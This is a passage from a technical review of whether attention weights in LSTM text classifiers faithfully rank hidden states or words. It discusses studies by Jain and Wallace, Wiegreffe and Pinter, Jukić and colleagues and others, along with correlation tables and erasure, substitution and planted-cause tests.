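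Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat maps from the plain and Diversity LSTMs for 200 examples from each of four datasets, with three people judging each example. The majority judged the Diversity LSTM's map the better explanation of the prediction in 72.3% of cases on Yelp, 62.2% on SNLI, 88.4% on Quora question pairs and 99.0% on the easiest bAbI questions. Like the figures for punctuation, these preferences are evidence that the attention weights are plausible, not that they are faithful.

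The more recent *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* targets plausibility directly by adding a term to the loss of a bidirectional LSTM. The term rewards concentrated weights, agreement with words that human annotators highlighted, or agreement with a simple rule based on parts of speech. Rewarding concentration and training on human highlights each brought the attention maps closer to the annotations on all three datasets. When the reward for concentration was too strong, attention could shrink to a single word per sentence, such as "with" and "rug" in a pair of sentences about children lying on a rug. Adding LSTM layers made the maps less plausible under every method.

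None of this tests faithfulness. An LSTM can satisfy such a loss by putting weight on the state at a highlighted word, even if that state carries evidence from elsewhere in the text. No one appears to have tested a remedy published since 2021 by erasing an LSTM's hidden states in order of attention rank.

### Agreement with other explanation methods

Mohankumar and colleagues also compared attention with the size of the gradient for each input word. The correlation was higher in the Diversity LSTM than in the plain one on 13 of 14 datasets. On the bAbI questions with two supporting statements, it rose from 0.16 to 0.70. The exception was SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

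Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, left attention out of the comparison and asked whether other methods agree better with *one another* after such training. They applied the conicity penalty and tying to a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention. Then they compared four methods that trace a prediction back to the input words: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input) and a variant of each. The average correlation between pairs of methods was:

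| Texts | Plain | Conicity penalty | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Types of question | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

F1 fell by no more than 0.03. Tying increased agreement on every dataset, while the conicity penalty reduced it on IMDB. Jukić and colleagues suggest that the mixing of information from different words in the hidden states causes both the disagreement between these methods and unfaithful attention.

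They acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, since several methods can share an error. One would also expect greater agreement if training had made the model simpler. For example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give identical results in a model that only adds up a contribution from each word vector, with fixed coefficients. The higher correlations are therefore consistent with less mixing of words, but they don't show that attention ranks the states correctly.

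### Explaining a model that is already in use

A retrained LSTM has different hidden states and attention weights, so its ranking explains only its own decisions, even if its accuracy is similar to the original model's. On SST, the plain LSTM misclassifies 18.21% of sentences and the Diversity LSTM misclassifies 20.05%. These error rates are consistent with the two models disagreeing on anywhere from about 2% to 38% of the sentences. Even where they predict the same class, they may do so for different reasons.

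A developer who wants to rely on the new ranking therefore has to deploy the new model. If the plain LSTM has already made decisions, for example about patients or loan applicants, a more transparent model trained afterwards can't explain them. The developer can compute the product ranking for the original model without retraining. Retraining is worthwhile mainly when people will read the attention weights themselves.

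## Checking the ranking with other tests

Besides erasing states in ranked order, researchers have tested attention in LSTM classifiers by comparing the weights with other measures of importance, replacing the weights, moving them into a simpler model, and training models on data with a known cause. The results seem to conflict, partly because the tests address different claims. Some tests concern the ranking of hidden states, others concern the ranking of words, and several check just whether the weights are the only possible explanation of a prediction.

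### Rank correlation with word importance

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One used the gradient, measured as the absolute rate at which the output changes with an input word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the class probabilities change after deleting a word and rerunning the model. Both measures apply to input words, so the comparison tests how attention ranks the words rather than the hidden states.

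To compare the rankings they used Kendall's τ. If $C$ is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then for $n$ words

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At a τ of 0.4, the rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, and at 0.1 they do so for 55%. The table gives the average τ for bidirectional LSTMs and for an encoder without recurrence, which transforms each word vector separately. Where it gives a range, the average differed between classes.

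| Texts | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No recurrence, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Medical records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Medical records, anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
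| bAbI, two supporting statements | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) found the same gap on hospital notes. The τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 for LSTMs and 0.55 to 0.89 for models without recurrence. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the gap. The model computes the weights from states that any word may have influenced, but a heat map displays the weights over single words.

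Part of the gap follows from the arithmetic. In a two-class model with a linear classifier and fixed attention weights, the score $s$ changes with the word vector $x_t$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \sum_i \alpha_i \left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} w$$

Without recurrence, only $h_t$ depends on $x_t$, so the sum in the gradient has one term, with $\alpha_t$ as a factor. The gradient therefore depends partly on the attention weight itself, and a high τ between the two does not independently confirm the ranking. In an LSTM, each word affects many states, so the sum combines the attention weights of those states.

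Low correlations for words are also weak evidence about states, for which Meister and colleagues found much higher ones.

### The weight of unimportant words

Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, and in a long text most pairs consist of two unimportant words. The IMDB reviews in these experiments average 179 words. Suppose ten words in a review of that length matter, and attention ranks those ten perfectly but orders the other 169 at random. Pairs within the 169 make up 14,196 of the 15,931 pairs, so the expected τ is 0.11. If attention instead ordered the 169 perfectly and put the ten important words last, τ would be 0.79.

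Jukić and colleagues make the same objection using a seven-word sentence, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two hypothetical methods both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words in opposite orders. The methods agree on the six pairs that include "great" and disagree on the other 15, so τ is −0.43. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and is 0.99 here. But one very large score can keep Pearson's correlation high even when all the other words are in the wrong order.

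Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from irrelevant words could lower attention's correlation with the other measures, but they offer two replies. First, the noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet these agreed more closely with each other than with attention on every dataset except SNLI. Second, it should also lower attention's correlations in encoders without recurrence, yet those were much higher than in recurrent encoders.

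Neither reply settles the question. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure a word's effect on the output, so they can agree even about tiny effects. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words. A test that erases states in ranked order depends much less on how the low-ranked states are ordered, provided the decision flips early.

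### Shuffled and substituted weights

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights among them 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small even when one state had held a large share of the attention. In a negative film review where the heat map highlights "waste", the median change was 0.006.

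The diabetes records were an exception, since shuffling the weights greatly changed the output for patients the model had identified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words almost always indicate diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when the model attends to other words. As with the modified LSTMs, shuffling tests whether the weights matter, not whether they rank the states correctly.

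They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but barely change the output. For text classification, they allowed the class probabilities to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose maximum is about 0.69, and for many texts the search came close to that maximum. In the review above, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" did not change the prediction.

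Such weights are easy to find in a two-class model. If one state's per-state score is above the model's score and another's is below it, some split of the attention between those two states gives exactly the original output. In the earlier five-state example, the model's score was 0.62, and states 2 and 4 had per-state scores of 3.0 and −2.0. Giving state 2 a weight of 0.524 and state 4 a weight of 0.476 also produces 0.62, with no attention left on state 1, which originally had half.

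This is evidence against the claim that the original weights are the only valid explanation, but it doesn't affect whether they rank the states correctly, because erasing states under the original weights has the same effects as before.

Jain and colleagues took LSTMs trained on hospital notes and replaced their learned attention weights with weights from a logistic regression, a linear model over word counts. They based each position's weight on the size of its word's coefficient. The replacement lowered AUC, the probability that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.01 to 0.05 on four tasks and raised it by 0.02 on the fifth, although the new weights often differed considerably from the learned ones. Several weightings can therefore support similar performance, even when one of them ignores the context around each word.

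### Tasks that hardly need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but challenged the use of substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, without using the layer that normally computes them, and had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the rest of the model into account.

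The simplest test is to train a second LSTM whose attention weights are always equal. If it does as well as the original, attention was not necessary for the task.

| Texts | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Medical records, anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 0.942 | 0.934 |
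| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the two news collections are poor test cases and drop them. This also matters for the correlation results, because newsgroup posts had some of the lowest values of τ. Bastings and Filippova add that translation models do much worse with equal attention weights, so findings from text classification may not carry over to tasks where attention is essential.

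A model trained with equal attention weights can find another way to do the task, while one that learned its weights may still depend on them. The equal-weights test therefore shows whether the task requires learned weights, and explaining one trained model requires changing that model's weights. How much a model depends on its weights also varies with training. Tutek and Šnajder's word-level techniques, for example, made LSTMs more sensitive to changed weights.

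Results on hospital notes suggest that τ can be low even on tasks where attention helps. Adding attention to an LSTM raised AUC by 0.08 to 0.13 on all five of Jain and colleagues' tasks, yet τ stayed below 0.5. Their baseline had no attention layer, however, so some of the gain may come from averaging over the whole note, which equal weights would also do.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight more models that differed from the original only in their random starting values. The attention weights changed surprisingly little on SST, but in the diabetes dataset they varied widely on records of patients without the disease. It is therefore less remarkable that an adversarial search can find very different weights for those records. Variation between runs doesn't itself show that attention is unfaithful, because each run produces a different model.

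### The LSTM's weights in a model without context

The best evidence in attention's favour comes from moving the weights into another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with an MLP that processes each word separately. During both training and testing, they made the MLP average its outputs using weights from another source. The table shows F1 for four sources of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
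|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial LSTM is trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. On all four datasets, the original LSTM's weights helped the MLP more than equal weights or the weights the MLP learned itself. The margin is close to sampling error on SST but very large on the diabetes records. Arbitrary weights could not do this, so the LSTM's weights had picked out words that are useful even to a model without access to their context.

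The adversarial figure for diabetes overstates the contrast, because that adversary's F1 had fallen to 0.690. IMDB gives a cleaner comparison because its adversary classified reviews as well as the original model did, with an F1 of 0.905. Even so, the MLP did much worse with that adversary's weights than with equal weights.

Useful weights need not be faithful, for two reasons. First, the test measures how well the MLP predicts the true label from the *words* at heavily weighted positions, not which *states* the LSTM's own decision depended on. In the toy sentence "not a good film", a heavy weight at "film" could faithfully reflect what that state contains, yet it would give the MLP a word that expresses no opinion. On IMDB, the adversary's weights may likewise be heavy on uninformative words but rank its own states correctly.

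Second, the weights can encode the LSTM's prediction. Suppose every review contains both "the" and "a", and the LSTM attends to "the" after classifying a review as positive and to "a" after classifying it as negative. The MLP would learn this code and classify the reviews as well as the LSTM, although neither word is evidence of sentiment. The combinatorial shortcut that Bai and colleagues demonstrated with the letters A to D works in a similar way.

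In a poster on this work, Wiegreffe and Pinter present the tests as conditions that attention should meet if it is a faithful explanation. Passing them doesn't prove that it is. The toy sentence shows that attention doesn't even need to succeed in a model without context to rank the states faithfully.

### Adversaries trained from start to finish

To train the adversarial LSTM, Wiegreffe and Pinter minimised

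$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The first term is the distance between their class probabilities, and the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, rewards the adversary for attending differently. A larger λ favours different attention over close imitation. Because one set of parameters has to serve every text, the adversary can't choose convenient weights for each text separately.

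This requirement made very different weights harder to reach but did not rule them out. On all four datasets, an adversary's F1 was within 0.01 of the original's, while its weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average. On IMDB, the divergence could rise to 0.615, close to the maximum, with no loss of F1. On the diabetes records, a divergence of 0.646 came with a 0.085 drop in F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the earlier method made attention seem considerably easier to manipulate than it is, but they confirm that adversaries exist and think this should make anyone looking for one true interpretation hesitate.

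An adversary of this kind is a separate model with its own encoder. It shows that the same predictions can come with different attention weights. Two models can compute the same predictions in different ways, and each model's weights could be faithful to its own computation. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a later summary of this work, cautions against applying one view of what attention weights mean to every case.

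### Why not use a saliency method?

Bastings and Filippova think much of this debate is beside the point, because most people who display attention weights want to know which input words mattered. The intended user is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, such as integrated gradients or deleting one word at a time, measure this directly. They typically follow the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step near the end, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network, so convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

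This argument is persuasive for ranking words, but it doesn't identify a method to trust. Jukić and colleagues compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT on the same bidirectional LSTMs and found an average τ of only 0.35 on SST and 0.28 on IMDB. These two saliency methods agreed no better than attention and gradients did in Jain and Wallace's experiments. A low τ between attention and a saliency method means that at least one ranking is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

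Bastings and Filippova also concede that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which tests saliency methods on LSTMs and BERT, notes that such scores do not show the model's logic or how words interact.

Word saliency scores input words rather than hidden states, but the product ranking is the counterpart of gradient times input for the attention layer. A developer who can compute the product ranking has little reason to rank states by the raw weights.

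A remaining defence of attention is that it might help people who aren't developers. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster. The case is weaker for attention trained without such supervision. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) examines LSTMs trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It compares their attention maps with words that annotators had highlighted. The maps were only loosely related to the highlights, and a simple rule that scores each word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence matched the highlights better. This comparison tests plausibility, so a model that relies on quirks of the dataset could fail it even if its attention were perfectly faithful.

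### Planted causes

Researchers can check a ranking without relying on another importance measure by building data in which they know what the model must use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this for bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels are random, a model can beat 50% accuracy on new reviews only by using the articles.

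In two further versions, the label determined the articles in only one half of the review. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 models on each version, and all had an accuracy above 97%. The table shows the average percentage of attention on the articles, with the articles' percentage of all words in brackets.

| Informative articles | Attention on informative articles | Attention on uninformative articles |
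|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3 (7.9) | none present |
| First half | 15.9 (4.1) | 5.9 (3.8) |
| Second half | 12.0 (3.8) | 12.6 (4.1) |

If attention ranked words faithfully, the informative articles should have received nearly all of it. In the first version, their share of the attention was barely larger than their share of the words. In the last version, uninformative articles received as much attention per word as informative ones. Results also varied greatly between training runs. When the first half was informative, one model placed almost all its attention on the informative articles, but this did not happen in the other runs.

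Explanations can succeed on this task. Zhou and colleagues also trained models that must select a few words before classifying the review, and in the first version these models selected the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting.

This is the clearest evidence that an LSTM's attention can fail to rank words, but it doesn't show whether attention also fails to rank states. In the first version, any one article reveals the label. The forward half of every state after that article can carry the label, as can the backward half of every state before it, so a heavy weight at "beer" may fall on a state that encodes the label. If all the states encode it, we can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one even with the erasure test.

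Jukić and colleagues point out that planted causes reveal the true importance of only the planted words, not the relative importance of the others. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* warns that different planted shortcuts might give different results.

### Information in the hidden states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, test the states directly. They ask whether states with more attention contain more information about the model's output:

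1. Rank the hidden states of each test text by attention weight.
2. Pool the states of equal rank across texts, so that all the top-ranked states form one group, all the second-ranked states another, and so on.
3. Sort the states into 50 to 200 clusters and the outputs into a few categories, and estimate the mutual information between the two for each rank.
4. Compare the order of the ranks by information with their order by average attention, using a version of τ that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily.

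For bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, the average τ was 0.92, the highest of the nine combinations of encoder and attention formula. Averaged over all encoders, additive attention scored 0.80 and scaled dot-product attention 0.45. Additive attention also did better in Chrysostomou and Aletras's word-deletion tests. Models with a low τ tended to spread their attention evenly, and Wen and colleagues warn against interpreting small differences between weights.

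They also checked how the match arises. When they kept the trained hidden states and trained a new attention layer, τ stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and trained a new encoder, τ fell on every dataset, by 0.07 to 1.70. So the attention layer learns where the informative states are, and the encoder doesn't simply move the information to positions that already have attention.

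Adversaries trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored almost as well as the original models, with τ lower by at most 0.09. This supports the idea that two models can make similar predictions with very different weights while each attends to its own informative states.

A τ of 0.92 doesn't mean attention ranks the states well within a text. Suppose the most attended state decides the output in 70% of texts and the second most attended state decides it in the other 30%. The top-ranked group then contains more information than the second, so the pooled order is perfect, although attention puts the wrong state first in 30% of texts. A state can also contain information about the output that the model doesn't use. The result is therefore compatible with Serrano and Smith's finding that attention ranks states better than chance but often worse than the gradient does.

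### Recent interventions outside text

Two studies from 2026 change what attention can use and measure the effect, though neither concerns recurrent hidden states. *CVTA* (2026) predicts several related time series at once. Like Serrano and Smith, it sets some weights to zero and rescales the rest, comparing the effect of masking the three most attended variables with that of masking the three least attended. Masking the bottom three had almost no effect on the error, and *CVTA* cites this as evidence that the weights are faithful.

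That result is weak evidence, because small bottom weights nearly guarantee it. If the erased weights sum to $\varepsilon$, the weighted average moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest distance between any two of the vectors. Even a ranking that puts all the important hidden states in the wrong order would pass this test. A harder test would compare the three hidden states with the largest attention weights to three chosen by gradient.

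In Won's speech model, six groups of handcrafted acoustic features attend over the layers of a frozen speech encoder. The same attention mechanism tracked the importance of these layers for replayed recordings (a correlation of +0.62) but not for synthetic speech (−0.28).

Won then removed the whole output of the attention mechanism. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. Attention tracked importance only where the model benefited from it, much as one would expect from Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test. The negative result for synthetic speech is less certain than the positive one. Neighbouring layers carry similar information and can make up for a missing one, so removing single layers may miss a relationship that exists.
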